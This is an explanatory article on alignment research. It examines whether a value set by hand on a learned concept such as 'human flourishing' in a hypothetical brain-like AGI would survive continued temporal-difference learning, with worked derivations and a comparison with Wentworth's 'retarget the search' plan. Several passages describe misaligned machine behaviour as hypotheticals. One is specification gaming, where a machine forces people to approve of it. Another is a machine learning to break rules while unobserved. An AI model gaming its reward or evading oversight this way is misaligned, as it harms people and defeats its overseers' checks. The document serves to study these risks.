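# Whether a value set by hand on a learned concept survives continued reinforcement learning

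## What it means to set a concept's value by hand

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a system learns from rewards and penalties what to seek and what to avoid. Animals and many artificial systems learn partly in this way. Brain-like AGI is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, with roughly the breadth of human ability, that would learn by algorithms similar to those the brain uses within a lifetime. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, studies how people might control what such a machine would want. In one of his proposals, designers would wait until the machine has learned a concept such as "human flourishing", find that concept inside it, and assign it a very high value. A value assigned this way is a hand-set value. Whether it would last is an open question, because the machine may keep learning what to value from its built-in rewards.

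### The learning part and the hardwired part

The proposal is based on a picture of the brain that Byrnes sets out in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (revised in January 2026). He divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the human brain and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. It learns from scratch, which means that its connections start out random and its outputs are useless to the animal at first, but gradually become useful with experience. The Steering Subsystem is the rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. It contains responses fixed by the genome, such as getting goosebumps in the cold or, in mice, fleeing from a dark shape expanding overhead. It also sends the Learning Subsystem its training signals.

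Reward is the training signal that matters most for what follows. A reward function is the built-in rule that issues reward or penalty. In animals it consists of innate drives such as hunger and pain, and the reward it issues is called innate reward. Byrnes uses differences in reward functions to explain how animals with similar learning machinery can turn out so different. A squirrel's brainstem might reward burying nuts in autumn, and a human's might reward high social status (he admits that this is oversimplified). A programmer could instead reward a growing bank balance or a better solar cell, and Byrnes expects that future machines will, by default, have drives like these that are unlike those of animals.

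The hardwired part has no direct access to learned concepts. The learning part starts out random, so the genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will come to represent debt, popularity or soy sauce, and it cannot directly attach a reward to them. A programmer who wants to reward "human flourishing" has the same problem, because the machine has not yet learned the concept when the programmer writes the reward function. This is why it is appealing to edit the machine later, once it has learned the concept.

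An essay in the magazine Asterisk, broadly sympathetic to Byrnes, calls his theory far from validated in its details, but cites some supporting evidence. Fei Chen and colleagues found in 2023 that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's distinct cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put its species-specific instructions there. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre, so even a small brain can carry many separate teaching signals. Neither finding shows what happens to a value set by hand. That depends less on the anatomy than on the assumption that a built-in rule issues rewards and a separate, learned part turns them into values. The essay also points out that large language models do not fit the theory, since their store of knowledge stays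 fixed after training. Without further learning, a value inserted into such a model would not wear away.

### Concepts, values and valence

The learning part contains a world model, which represents how things are and predicts what will happen. In *[Valence series] 1. Introduction* (2023), Byrnes gives the example of a shopper who wants a bouncy ball, sees one land without bouncing, stops expecting it to bounce, and buys a different ball. A concept is a learned pattern in the world model that becomes active when the system thinks of a certain thing, such as that ball or the moon.

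The value function, also called the critic, sits alongside the world model. It learns from past rewards to score thoughts, plans or situations as good or bad. For example, people who have dropped a heavy ball on a foot will then see doing that as a bad idea.

Byrnes uses the word "valence" for the good-or-bad score that a thought receives at a given moment. If the thought of opening the window has positive valence, it stays in mind, and the person may well get up and open the window. If it has negative valence, the brain drops the thought and looks for another. The score belongs to the thought rather than to the activity, so going to the gym can be appealing when thought of as keeping a New Year's resolution and unappealing when thought of as visiting a loud, cold, smelly room.

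Much of the time this score comes from the value function alone. Suppose someone who feels cold climbs the stairs to fetch a sweater. For half a minute nothing pleasant happens, and the hardwired part receives no evidence either way, so the score is the value function's guess, which keeps the person climbing. When the person puts on the sweater, warmth and touch trigger innate reward, and the hardwired part overrides the guess. The override also corrects the value function for next time. Because the score can come from either source, Byrnes calls valence a mixture of what textbooks separate into reward and value.

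### How reward trains value

The standard account of such correction is temporal-difference (TD) learning. Its hallmark, according to Daley, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Action-Value Temporal-Difference Methods That Learn State Values*, is bootstrapping: it uses value predictions to generate new value predictions. The rule fits on one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

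Here s is the present situation (or thought), V(s) is its current value, s′ is the next situation, and r is the reward received on the way there. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes what comes later count somewhat less. The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between the expected value and the reward plus next value that followed. The learning rate α is the fraction of that error added to the value, and the arrow means that the result replaces the old value.

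Suppose a hungry person is riding a bus to a restaurant. In this invented example, being on the bus has a value of 2 and sitting at the table, which comes next, has a value of 5. No food has arrived yet, so r = 0. With γ = 0.9 and α = 0.1, the prediction error is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5, and the value of the bus ride rises to 2 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 2.25. It rises without any reward because what came next was better than expected. If the table had been worth only 1, the error would have been −1.1 and the value of the bus ride would have fallen to 1.89.

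Byrnes argues that brains can learn long plans because concepts persist. "I'm getting lunch" is active on the bus and still active at the first bite, so a reward at the first bite can raise the value of the whole idea at once. He calculates that if value passed back from a reward only one moment at a time, in steps of 0.3 seconds, learning to plan a holiday a month ahead would take some ten million previous holidays. If he is right about concepts, they carry much of the value a brain assigns, which makes them a natural place to intervene.

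He also doubts that the brain exactly follows the textbook rule, in which V estimates the discounted sum of all future rewards. He thinks the brain's critic comes closer to predicting the next innate verdict, whenever that arrives. For example, people do not remember a stubbed toe that hurt for 40 seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for 20. Under either rule, what follows a thought corrects the value of that thought.

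### The moon-lover

In 2023 Byrnes combined these pieces into a plan he called mediocre. In his opening example, the person you admire most tells you, at an impressionable moment, that the moon is wonderful, and this sinks in a hundred times more deeply than such remarks usually do. You would probably spend more time looking at the moon. You might collect moon-themed trading cards or volunteer when NASA wanted astronauts for a lunar trip, and you would strongly oppose a villain who planned to blow the moon up. In Byrnes's terms, changing one entry in your value function has changed a great many of your plans.

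Changing the value of one concept can affect many thoughts because each thought combines several concepts. Byrnes models the value function as roughly additive, a simplification he considers not too unrealistic. The value of a thought is a weighted average of the values of its concepts, and the weights depend on what the thinker attends to. For illustration, suppose that in the thought of a moon poster on the wall, "the moon" has a weight of 0.5 and a value of 1, "poster on the wall" has a weight of 0.3 and a value of 2, and "white circle on black" has a weight of 0.2 and a value of 0. The thought scores 1.1. If only the moon's value changes, to 100, the thought scores 50.6. The villain's plan also contains the moon, but there the moon is first present and then absent. Byrnes believes that such a sequence scores negatively, for reasons related to how TD learning compares one moment with the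 next, though he says he is unsure of the details.

People assign values to bare concepts, such as the moon. Byrnes acknowledges that this makes little sense, because only a plan or a state of the world can sensibly be good or bad. But a chain of reasons for doing something has to end in a thought that simply feels good or bad.

To set the value by hand in a machine, developers would first let it learn about the world, including human language, until it must have some concept of human flourishing. They would then find the activity that corresponds to the concept, for instance by playing the machine videos and recording what becomes active when a character says "human flourishing". After checking more closely that this activity represents the concept itself, and not "a person saying these words in a video", they would give it an extremely high value and perhaps set the value of everything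 else to zero. Byrnes picked human flourishing partly because a system can match it to recognisable real situations, and partly because "I am being helpful" would be hard to locate from outside, since a machine that only pretended to be helpful would behave the same way.

If everything else is set to zero, the machine has to work out afresh how each useful habit, such as charging its battery, serves human flourishing. An all-knowing planner could do this, but a real one probably needs to value such habits directly. Byrnes therefore suggests letting the old values fade gradually while the learning algorithm gives new value to whatever proves useful for flourishing. He expects these means to end up with less value than flourishing itself, but concedes that the machine might, on reflection, come to prefer the means.

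He has no strong reason to believe that the plan as a whole would work or that it would fail. It is the least bad plan he knows, in case someone published a dangerous brain-like algorithm tomorrow. He defines success as a future much better than the present, not the best possible one. The machine would have motives unlike those of any person or animal, its concept of flourishing might stop being coherent as it learned more, and the plan gives nobody control over what would happen then.

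### An entry that no reward taught

A concept normally gets its value from past rewards. In a discussion below the proposal, a reader gave the example of children who love sweets, eat as many as they like, feel sick, and want fewer afterwards. The reader saw this as shallow tastes maturing. Byrnes described it mechanically. Eating sweets had brought innate reward, so the concept had a high value. Overeating then brought a penalty from the brainstem, which lowered that value. The innate circuit changes the child's desires regardless of what the child thought of them before.

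A hand-set value has no history of learning behind it. If the update rule keeps running, it treats the new value as a prediction like any other. A value of 100 is a high prediction. If the rewards and values that follow are lower than predicted, the error is negative and the value falls, at a pace that depends largely on the learning rate and on how often the concept is active. The moon-lover example makes it plausible that a sudden new value would redirect behaviour. But it gives no reason to expect the value to be intact ten years later, since a real moon-lover would still have a brainstem and get cold and tired on long nights outdoors.

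Byrnes replied to the reader that he had designed the scenario to have more or less no further editing of desires after the single intervention, and acknowledged that this makes it a very unhuman plan. On those terms, innate reward poses no threat to the assigned value, because it is no longer used to train the machine. His account of the two subsystems gives some reason to think a capable machine could run this way. He argues there that a machine that starts out knowing nothing probably needs an innate drive for curiosity, but a knowledgeable one could do without it, having learned that seeking information is useful. Yet the plan also relies on the learning algorithm to give value to useful habits, so value learning cannot stop altogether. Developers who want their machine to keep improving may also prefer to leave some rewards on.

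Designers have four main options if the learning continues. They could stop value updates, or allow them only in certain situations or for certain parts of the value function. They could change the reward function so that the system earns reward when the chosen concept is active in its thoughts or when some judge finds it realised in the world. They could rely on the machine to protect the value, on the theory that an agent that values human flourishing and understands its own learning would foresee the loss of that value and act to prevent it. Finally, they could let the value change, since keeping a value that people set early, on a concept the machine then understood poorly, may do more harm than losing it.

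## The view that unchanged rewards will erase the value

If designers set a high value on a concept by hand but leave the innate rewards and the value learning unchanged, the value will probably fade. The argument for this view is that a learned value is a forecast of reward, which experience corrects when it is false. If a friend secretly gave a bad restaurant five stars in your notebook, you would go there, perhaps several times, but the food would still be bad and you would eventually lower the rating.

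Byrnes makes the case most forcefully in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). He describes two learning algorithms that run side by side throughout life. One learns how the world works, as when someone hears that the capital of Uganda is Kampala. The other changes desires in response to reward, as when someone enjoys a new activity and wants to do it again. It can also remove desires, so a depressed person who finds old pleasures unpleasant may stop wanting them. Byrnes argues that the two algorithms together fit desires ever more closely to the reward function, and that people who plan to prevent this should expect it to happen in ways they did not think of.

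He applies this to his own proposal, the *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* (2023). When he restated it in 2025, he made explicit that designers must also turn off the algorithm that updates desires, or patch it so that the desire for human flourishing can never fade and no other desire can become comparably strong. So he does not expect the value to last without one of these changes, and he says he has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023.

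Erosion of the value matters because Byrnes expects the machine's desires to end up fitting the reward function too well, including its mistakes. This leads to specification gaming, which means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. If the reward depends on human approval, for example, a machine could get more of it by kidnapping people's families and forcing them to approve. Byrnes also describes a slower route, in which a machine in a laboratory receives a penalty for breaking rules only when somebody catches it. Small violations that nobody notices bring reward, so the machine comes to value breaking rules unnoticed, and larger violations follow. If designers had set a high value on honesty beforehand, that value would fall during this process because honesty would keep bringing less reward than forecast.

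In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes a dilemma about whether designers should stop the updates. If the updates continue, new technology will eventually create situations in which the built-in labels of good and bad no longer match what the designers meant. If the updates stop, the machine's understanding will keep changing and the old values will lose their meaning. Byrnes finds both options hard to accept, but mostly favours continuing if he has to choose. One can therefore accept the prediction that the value will fade without accepting any particular remedy.

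### What a learned value forecasts

In the textbook version of TD learning, the correct value of a situation is the average of

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on, and γ is the discount factor. The simplest learners are table-based, which means that they store a separate number for every situation. *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning* (2023) includes a theorem for this case: under certain conditions, the learned values converge with probability one to the correct ones. The starting values do not appear anywhere in the sum.

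A thought experiment shows what happens to the edit itself. Take two copies of a machine with identical values, and raise the value of one concept in one copy. Then give both copies exactly the same experiences. Let D(s) be the amount by which the edited copy's value for situation s exceeds the other's. Subtracting one copy's TD update from the other's gives

D(s) ← D(s) + α[γD(s′) − D(s)]

The reward r cancels out because both copies received it, so the size of the rewards does not affect what happens to the excess. The excess behaves as a value would if every reward were zero, so the calculations below can set reward to zero without losing much generality. The weak point is the assumption that both copies have identical experiences. The edit is meant to change what the machine does, and that changes what it goes on to experience.

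The following four results are derived from the update rule under simple assumptions. Nobody has observed them in a brain-like AGI.

### Derivation 1: one concept and no reward

Suppose a concept comes to mind, no reward arrives, and the thought leads to nothing of value. Then r = 0 and V(s′) = 0, so the update becomes

V ← V + α(0 + 0 − V) = (1 − α)V

Each visit removes the same fraction of whatever is left. After n visits, a starting value V₀ has shrunk to (1 − α)ⁿV₀. With a learning rate of 0.1, a value of 100 falls to 90 after one visit, to about 35 after 10 and to about 10 after 22. A lower learning rate stretches the process out without changing its shape:

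| Learning rate α | Value after 10 visits | Visits until the value is below 50 | Visits until it is below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35 | 7 | 22 |
| 0.01 | 90 | 69 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 99 | 693 | 2,302 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a concept that is used often loses its value quickly. At a rate of 0.001, the value of a concept that comes to mind a hundred times a day falls from 100 to 10 in just over three weeks.

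If the thought brings some reward, only the value in excess of that reward disappears. If the concept reliably brings a reward of 5, its value moves from 100 toward 5 instead of 0, and after 10 visits at α = 0.1 it is 5 + 95 × 0.35, or about 38. Extinction, the fading of an animal's learned response once reward stops, looks similar from outside but may have a different cause.

Time alone does not erase a hand-set value. The table-based rule in *An Adiabatic Theorem for Policy Tracking with TD-learning* (2020) updates only the value of the current situation. A value of 100 set on a concept that never comes to mind would still be 100 after a decade, but the machine would never act on it. Thoughts with high valence tend to stay in mind, so a very high value makes the concept active more often, and learning corrects it faster. Byrnes gives the example of a person who fondly recalls a massage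 too many times and finds the memory gradually less motivating, because learning continues during the recollection.

The decay formula assumes that the thought ends after one step. Concepts often stay active for many moments in a row, and then the value of the next moment is the concept's own value. The prediction error is γV − V, so each moment multiplies the value by 1 − α(1 − γ). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, that factor is 0.99. A value of 100 is still about 90 after 10 moments and takes 230 moments to fall below 10, which is about ten times slower than when the thought ends after one step. A discount factor closer to 1 slows the decay further, and at exactly 1 the value does not fall while the thought continues.

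Convergence theorems usually allow the learning rate to decline over time, but only slowly enough that the sum of all the rates is infinite. If the rate starts at 0.1 and halves after every visit, the sum is only 0.2, and a value of 100 never falls below about 81. Designers could use such a schedule to make the value last, but they would be limiting the learning instead of leaving it as it was.

### Derivation 2: a concept that shares its thoughts with others

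In Byrnes's simplified model of a brain-like machine, the value of a thought combines the values of the concepts in it, so the machine does not store a separate value for every possible thought. *Almost Sure Convergence of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (Wang and Zhang, 2024) gives the standard rule for learning such values, linear TD. The rule computes one prediction error for the whole thought, then changes each concept's value by the product of that error, the learning rate and the concept's activity. Every active concept's value is therefore corrected, whichever of them caused the error.

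Suppose the chosen concept has a value of 100 and always appears with exactly one of N companions, each of which starts at 0. For simplicity, the value of a thought is the sum of these two values. No reward arrives, and each thought leads to nothing. The chosen concept then settles at 100/(N + 1), and each companion settles at -100/(N + 1).

Each update lowers the values of the chosen concept and the companion present by the same amount, so the chosen concept's total drop equals the sum of the companions' drops. Learning stops only when every thought scores 0, which requires each companion's value to cancel the chosen concept's. If the chosen concept ends at w, it has dropped by 100 − w, and each of the N companions has dropped from 0 to −w, for a total of Nw. Setting 100 − w = Nw gives w = 100/(N + 1).

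Suppose the machine only ever thinks about human flourishing in connection with its laboratory, so that flourishing has a single companion. Flourishing then ends up with a value of 50 and the laboratory with −50, which nobody intended. Half of the hand-set value remains, so if the machine later thinks about flourishing in a hospital, a setting to which it attaches no value, the thought scores 50. The thought of flourishing in the laboratory scores 0, and someone who tests only that thought will wrongly conclude that the hand-set value has gone.

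The chosen concept loses more of its value when it appears with more companions, falling to 10 with nine and to 1 with 99. A companion that has already become negative offsets part of the false value, which makes the prediction error small. A new companion starts at 0 and offsets nothing, so the error equals the chosen concept's whole remaining value. After only nine visits at α = 0.1, the chosen concept is at about 57 if the companion was the same each time and about 39 if it was new each time.

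Variety also separates concepts that used to occur together. Suppose the machine starts thinking about the laboratory without flourishing, and again no reward follows. The laboratory's value of −50 is now too low, so it rises towards 0. It then no longer fully cancels the value of flourishing, and the next thought that contains both produces a new negative error. This continues until both values reach 0. The result is the same if flourishing sometimes occurs alone but the laboratory never does.

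Linear TD converges to a single set of weights, wherever it started, when the features are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Wang and Zhang dropped that requirement and proved that the weights still approach a set of solutions, and that the value of practically every situation is the same under all of them. In an idealised version of the rule without random fluctuations, the individual weights settle at a point that depends on where they began. An additive value function can therefore retain traces of an edit in its weights after the edit has stopped affecting the value of any familiar thought. These traces affect only the values of new combinations of features, and if those combinations become common, learning corrects their values too.

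The equal split depends on both concepts being equally active. If the chosen concept gets twice the attention of a single companion, and both the thought's value and the updates scale with attention, the chosen concept ends at 20 and the companion at −40. So the value erodes most in thoughts that are mainly about the chosen concept, where designers would most want it to count.

How fast this happens depends on how a machine represents its situation. In *Loss Dynamics of Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning*, Bordelon, Masset and colleagues (2023) derived learning curves for value functions that add up the contributions of many features. They compared their formulas with simulations of movement around a two-dimensional grid, using features that resembled place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that respond to particular locations. Widening or narrowing the area each artificial cell responded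 to changed how fast the values improved and how much error remained. In their formula, the starting error shrinks through repeated multiplication, much like (1 − α)ⁿ, but it shrinks much faster for some combinations of features than for others.

Bordelon and colleagues also found that the error plateaus if the learning rate stays fixed and each update uses only a small sample of experience. The plateau comes from the randomness of new samples and would appear whatever the starting values were, so it does not mean that a hand-set value has partly survived.

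### Derivation 3: an edit that equals a bonus and an equal charge

Designers can guide a learner by changing its starting values or by adding extra rewards. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that the two methods have the same effect for one important kind of extra reward.

The extra rewards come from a method by Ng, Harada and Russell (1999). Adding rewards to help a learner, a practice known as shaping, can easily distract it from its real task. Ng and colleagues avoided this by giving each situation s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adding the following reward for each move from s to s′:

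F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

They proved that, under standard conditions, this leaves the best policy, or rule for choosing actions, unchanged. Suppose designers give "people are flourishing" a potential of 100 and everything else a potential of 0, with γ = 0.9. A machine that enters that situation receives a bonus of 0.9 × 100 = 90. If it leaves on the next step, it receives a penalty of 100, which discounts to 90 at the time of entry. If it stays, it receives a penalty of 10 on every step, and these also add up to 90 after discounting. The bonus and the penalties cancel whatever the machine does. More generally, the discounted shaping rewards from any starting situation s₀ add up to −Φ(s₀) under every policy, so they cannot change which policy is best.

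Wiewiora compared two learners that use Q-learning, a form of TD learning that keeps a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each situation s. One starts with ordinary values and receives the shaping rewards, while the other receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to the value of every action in s. Wiewiora proved that if both have the same experiences, their values change by the same amounts at every step.

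The proof is by induction. At the start neither learner has changed anything, so the claim holds. Now suppose that all the changes so far have been equal, and both learners move from s to s′. The shaped learner's extra reward adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to its prediction error. The other learner's values are higher by Φ(s′) for the next situation and by Φ(s) for the current one, which adds the same amount to its error. The two errors are equal, so the next changes are equal too.

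The learners also choose actions with the same probabilities, as long as their choices depend only on differences between the available actions' values. Most common methods meet this condition, including always taking the action with the highest value, because adding the same number to every action's value does not change their order. Giving a situation a starting value of 100 is therefore equivalent to rewarding the machine for arriving there and later taking the reward back. This can change behaviour a lot for a while, but it does not change the best policy. Loading a critic trained elsewhere into a new agent also sets initial values, although modern critics are usually neural networks, which the proof does not cover.

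In *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025) proved a version of the policy result for tasks with a fixed number of steps. They also showed how a bad potential can mislead a learner, using the example of a robot learning to walk down a hallway. The correct values are 5.0 for being unsteady and 5.5 for being steady, but the values estimated from recordings of an incompetent demonstrator were −23 for unsteady and −42 for steady. A potential based on these estimates would penalise the robot for steadying itself. The best policy would still be to become steady, but the robot would have to learn this despite misleading signals.

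Wiewiora proved the equivalence for table-based values and did not settle whether it holds in continuous situations. His learners also choose actions from stored values, whereas Byrnes's machine scores whole plans that it imagines. The equivalence also requires the potential to stay fixed. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that if the potential changes during learning, the best policy stays the same but a one-off change to the starting values no longer has the same effect as shaping. Wiewiora's proof therefore would not cover designers who kept topping up the hand-set value.

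Müller and Kudenko also stress that the potential must be 0 wherever an episode ends. Otherwise, a machine that stops after receiving a bonus on arrival keeps the bonus, because no later step subtracts it. A hand-set value on a final situation likewise acts like a permanent reward if no later update can correct it, and the values of the situations that lead up to it rise to match. A machine that runs continuously has no such endings, so designers could use this exception only by adding an artificial ending.

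The most serious limit of the policy result is that it concerns the best policy, which a learner may need a great deal of experience to find. Müller and Kudenko demonstrated this with an agent that had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They gave the agent the best possible potential, the correct value of each square, and varied the initial Q-values, which did not change the best policy. With every initial Q-value set to −1 or to 1, the agent still had not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps. With initial values of 0 it found one quickly but took much longer to perform consistently, and with 0.01 it did both quickly.

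Wiewiora points out that when starting values are too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. High starting values avoid this in predictable environments, because the agent tries each promising option, gets less reward than predicted and moves on. A high hand-set value is therefore an error that the machine will soon test. But Byrnes suggests setting everything else to 0, and if an activity with a value of 0 would bring a lot of innate reward, the machine may not try it for a long time. The early effects of the edit could therefore last longest for activities the machine doesn't try.

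A false value could disappear quickly in some environments but guide behaviour for a very long time in others. In *Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Dann, Mansour and colleagues (2022) studied agents that usually take the action that looks best but occasionally choose at random. In the worst case, their bound on the number of attempts such an agent needs to learn a task grows exponentially with the task's length. With two actions and a random choice one time in ten, each extra step multiplies the bound by about 20. Dann and colleagues also explain that simple exploration often works well in practice because many tasks have better options close to what the agent already does.

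Some effects of early exploration could be permanent. If two ways of life tie for the highest innate reward, the machine may keep to the one that the hand-set value led it to try first. The machine may also do something irreversible, such as giving people secure control over its power supply while it still values human flourishing. Even if that value later fades, the machine can no longer try the alternatives. Both possibilities are consistent with the policy result, which does not determine which of several equally good policies a learner will adopt, or how quickly, if ever, it will find the best one. But in both cases a consequence of the value lasts, even though the value itself may have faded.

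### Derivation 4: no reward and no discounting

The argument so far relies partly on discounting. When the discount factor γ is below 1, a full round of updates brings two different value functions closer together, so only one value function is stable. Without discounting, neither result is guaranteed.

In a simple example, two thoughts, A and B, alternate endlessly without reward, with γ = 1 and α = 0.1. A's value starts at 100 and B's at 0. The machine first moves A's value a tenth of the way towards B's, to 90, then moves B's a tenth of the way towards A's, to 9. After the next round, A is at about 82 and B at about 16. Each round shrinks the gap by 19%, and the two values converge near 47.

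At that point learning stops, because the value of each thought correctly predicts the value of the next. Any value that both thoughts share is stable, whether it is 3 or 1,000. The value they settle on depends on the history. If the machine updates B first, they meet near 53. The hand-set value has therefore spread across both thoughts rather than vanished. In a longer loop it spreads more thinly. If one of 100 thoughts starts at 100 and the others start at 0, all of them would settle near 1 with a very small learning rate.

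This preserves the number, but the machine now assigns the same value to the thought the designers chose and the one they did not, so the edit no longer leads it to favour either. If the shared value is positive, the machine may be more inclined to stay with whatever it is thinking, which is not what the designers wanted.

The same difficulty arises for learners that maximise long-run average reward without discounting. Tian, Paschalidis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* that the equation defining the correct values then has more than one solution. *Finite Sample Analysis of Linear Temporal Difference Learning with Arbitrary Features* (2025) also describes the average-reward value function as one of many stable ones. The simplest table-based version of the method had no proof that it converges to a stable point for more than 25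 years, until *Asymptotic and Finite Sample Analysis of Nonexpansive Stochastic Approximations with Markovian Noise* (2024) supplied one. Even then, the aim is to find the values only up to a constant added to all of them. Tian and colleagues describe an earlier result in which the end point depends on the sequence of experiences, so separate runs can end with different values.

Tian and colleagues also remove the ambiguity by requiring the values, weighted by how often each situation occurs, to average 0. Their algorithm, which samples two independent streams of experience, then converges to the same answer from any starting values. A change in the learning algorithm can therefore erase even the shared constant that undiscounted learning would otherwise keep.

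Byrnes's account of the brain includes the undiscounted case. While someone works on a maths problem in their head, the hardwired part has almost no evidence about how well it is going, so the value function's guess stands. Byrnes treats learning during such periods as TD learning with no reward and no discounting. On his account, a hand-set value would at first mostly spread to neighbouring thoughts. But the hardwired part does sometimes override the guess. Suppose it overrides the guess with 0 whenever B occurs, and so holds B's value at 0. A's value then moves a tenth of the way towards 0 on each visit, falling to 35 after 10 visits and to 10 after 22, just as if A had no successor. A single thought whose value is regularly overridden in this way can remove the value of all the thoughts that keep leading to it.

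How fast such a machine's value for "human flourishing" would fade therefore depends partly on how often thoughts about flourishing lead to a signal from its innate reward function. The value might last a long time, and spread to related ideas, if the machine mostly reflected on flourishing in the abstract. Acting on the value every day would repeatedly expose the machine to cold, damage, low batteries or whatever else its reward function covered.

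### Erosion needs a prediction error while the concept is active

In an additive value function, one update changes the value of a concept by

α × (prediction error) × (activity of the concept)

If any of the three factors is 0, the value does not change. The value erodes lastingly only if the errors are also negative on average, since positive errors push it back up. Unchanged rewards therefore erase only those hand-set values that the machine uses, that predict more reward than actually follows, and that learning can still correct.

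A concept can lose value because of an error that something else caused. Suppose looking at the moon reliably brings a reward of 10 and has a value of 10. One night is bitterly cold, the reward is only 4, and the person has no expectations about cold nights yet. The error is −6. At α = 0.1, the moon and the cold both lose 0.6, although the moon was as rewarding as ever. On the next warm night, the moon brings a reward of 10, which is more than its reduced value of 9.4, so its value starts to recover. A hand-set value without matching rewards would fall in the same way, but nothing would restore it.

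The update rule also determines how much reward is needed to maintain such a value. If a thought with a value of 100 ends at once and nothing of value follows, it must bring a reward of 100 each time. If it stays active and γ is 0.9, the value holds steady when r + 0.9 × 100 = 100, which requires a reward of 10 at every moment. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 per moment is enough. An unchanged reward function would supply these rewards only by coincidence, because its designers wrote it before the machine had the concept.

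## The view that value updates should be stopped or limited

Designers who don't want to change the reward function can try to keep a hand-set value from eroding by changing the learning rate or the update rule that includes that rate.

Byrnes explores this option in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, where "sculpting" means reward reshaping desires. He describes two learning algorithms, one that learns facts and one that updates desires. He rules out stopping the fact-learning algorithm because an AGI must keep learning how the world works to get anything important done. Stopping the desire-updating algorithm seems to him "less crazy", especially if designers stop it only in some situations.

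A machine that stopped updating its desires might be less capable. Byrnes thinks this depends on how much of its competence comes from foresight, which doesn't need new desires, and how much comes from habits, which do need them. If the habits matter, he would let the machine keep acquiring desires, but with a patch that prevents the desire its designers chose, for human flourishing, from ever fading and prevents any other desire from becoming comparably strong. He considers this patch more realistic than switching off the algorithm that updates desires.

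Byrnes does not strongly advocate the approach. He places his own plan at the extreme under-sculpting end of a continuum, with plans that rely on a good reward function further along it. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he calls the choice of reward function by far the most important place to intervene. The patch is still worth examining in detail because its first condition is easy to meet without achieving anything.

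### Which part of the machine holds the goal

Byrnes's patch works only on a machine whose values are separate from its beliefs. The best-known related plan doesn't require this separation. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed it in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) under the slogan "Just Retarget the Search". Interpretability is the study of what a trained network's internal activity represents. Wentworth assumes that training produces a network containing a general-purpose search, a procedure that takes any goal and looks for a way to reach it. He also assumes that the network forms a concept of something worth aiming at, such as human values or what the user intends. Designers would locate both and rewire the search so that the concept becomes its target.

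Byrnes considers the two plans similar in spirit. The main difference is that he expects beliefs and desires to be two separate, though connected, learned structures, because programmers will have written that division into the source code. Wentworth expects one larger learned structure that implicitly contains both. After the edit, a programmer working on Byrnes's machine can set the learning rate for desires to zero and let beliefs keep updating. In Wentworth's machine, the same training process may adjust the beliefs, the search and the target together, so the programmer has no separate rate to turn off.

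Wentworth thinks designers would probably have to retarget the search regularly during training, even while it is only partly formed, because the system might otherwise become misaligned before they retargeted it. Regular retargeting would also repair damage that later training did to earlier edits.

Readers of *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* questioned whether trained systems will contain such a search. One argued that a model limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans, so most of its skill must lie in choosing which few plans to generate, and a new target might leave that part unchanged. Another pointed to the chess program Stockfish, whose endgame tables would be useless for collecting as many pawns as possible. Wentworth replied that many shortcuts depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. In a maze, for instance, straight-line distance is a useful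 guide between any two points. He added that a search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that designers would need to change only the outermost goal.

Byrnes's machine has a milder form of the same problem, because it learned the values of its habits under its old goals and has to relearn those values.

Byrnes also cites Seth Herd's *Goals selected from learned knowledge* (2024), which groups the two plans together because in each, designers wait until the system has learned a great deal and then select its goal from the concepts it has formed. Herd adds a third plan, an agent built on a language model, whose designers state its goal in ordinary words. That agent needs a good grasp of language but no separate value function or internal search. A prediction error cannot lower the value of a sentence in its instructions, although further training could change how closely the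 model follows them. Herd acknowledges that reinforcement learning alongside the written goal would bring back the usual problems. All these plans also depend on designers being able to pause training at a suitable time, which Herd thinks likely because deep networks have so far learned at a fairly predictable pace.

### Setting every learning rate to zero

One test case is enough to compare the possible changes to Byrnes's machine. Designers set the value of the concept "human flourishing" to 100 by hand, and the environment gives no reward for it. As in the earlier derivations, the value of a thought is the sum of the values of its concepts, each fully active, and nothing of value follows the thought. The learning rate is 0.1 unless designers change it. The results below follow from this simplified model, which Byrnes did not work out in equations.

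If designers set the learning rate to zero for every concept, the value of flourishing stays at 100 no matter how often the system thinks about it, and no other concept's value changes to compensate.

Byrnes nevertheless considers a global stop too crude. Such a stop resembles early stopping, a standard remedy for overfitting in machine learning. A statistical model tends to learn the broad pattern in its data before the noise, so developers stop training before it learns much of the noise. Programmers who stopped updates to a machine's desires would similarly hope that early updates teach it what they meant and that only later updates teach it the loopholes in the reward function.

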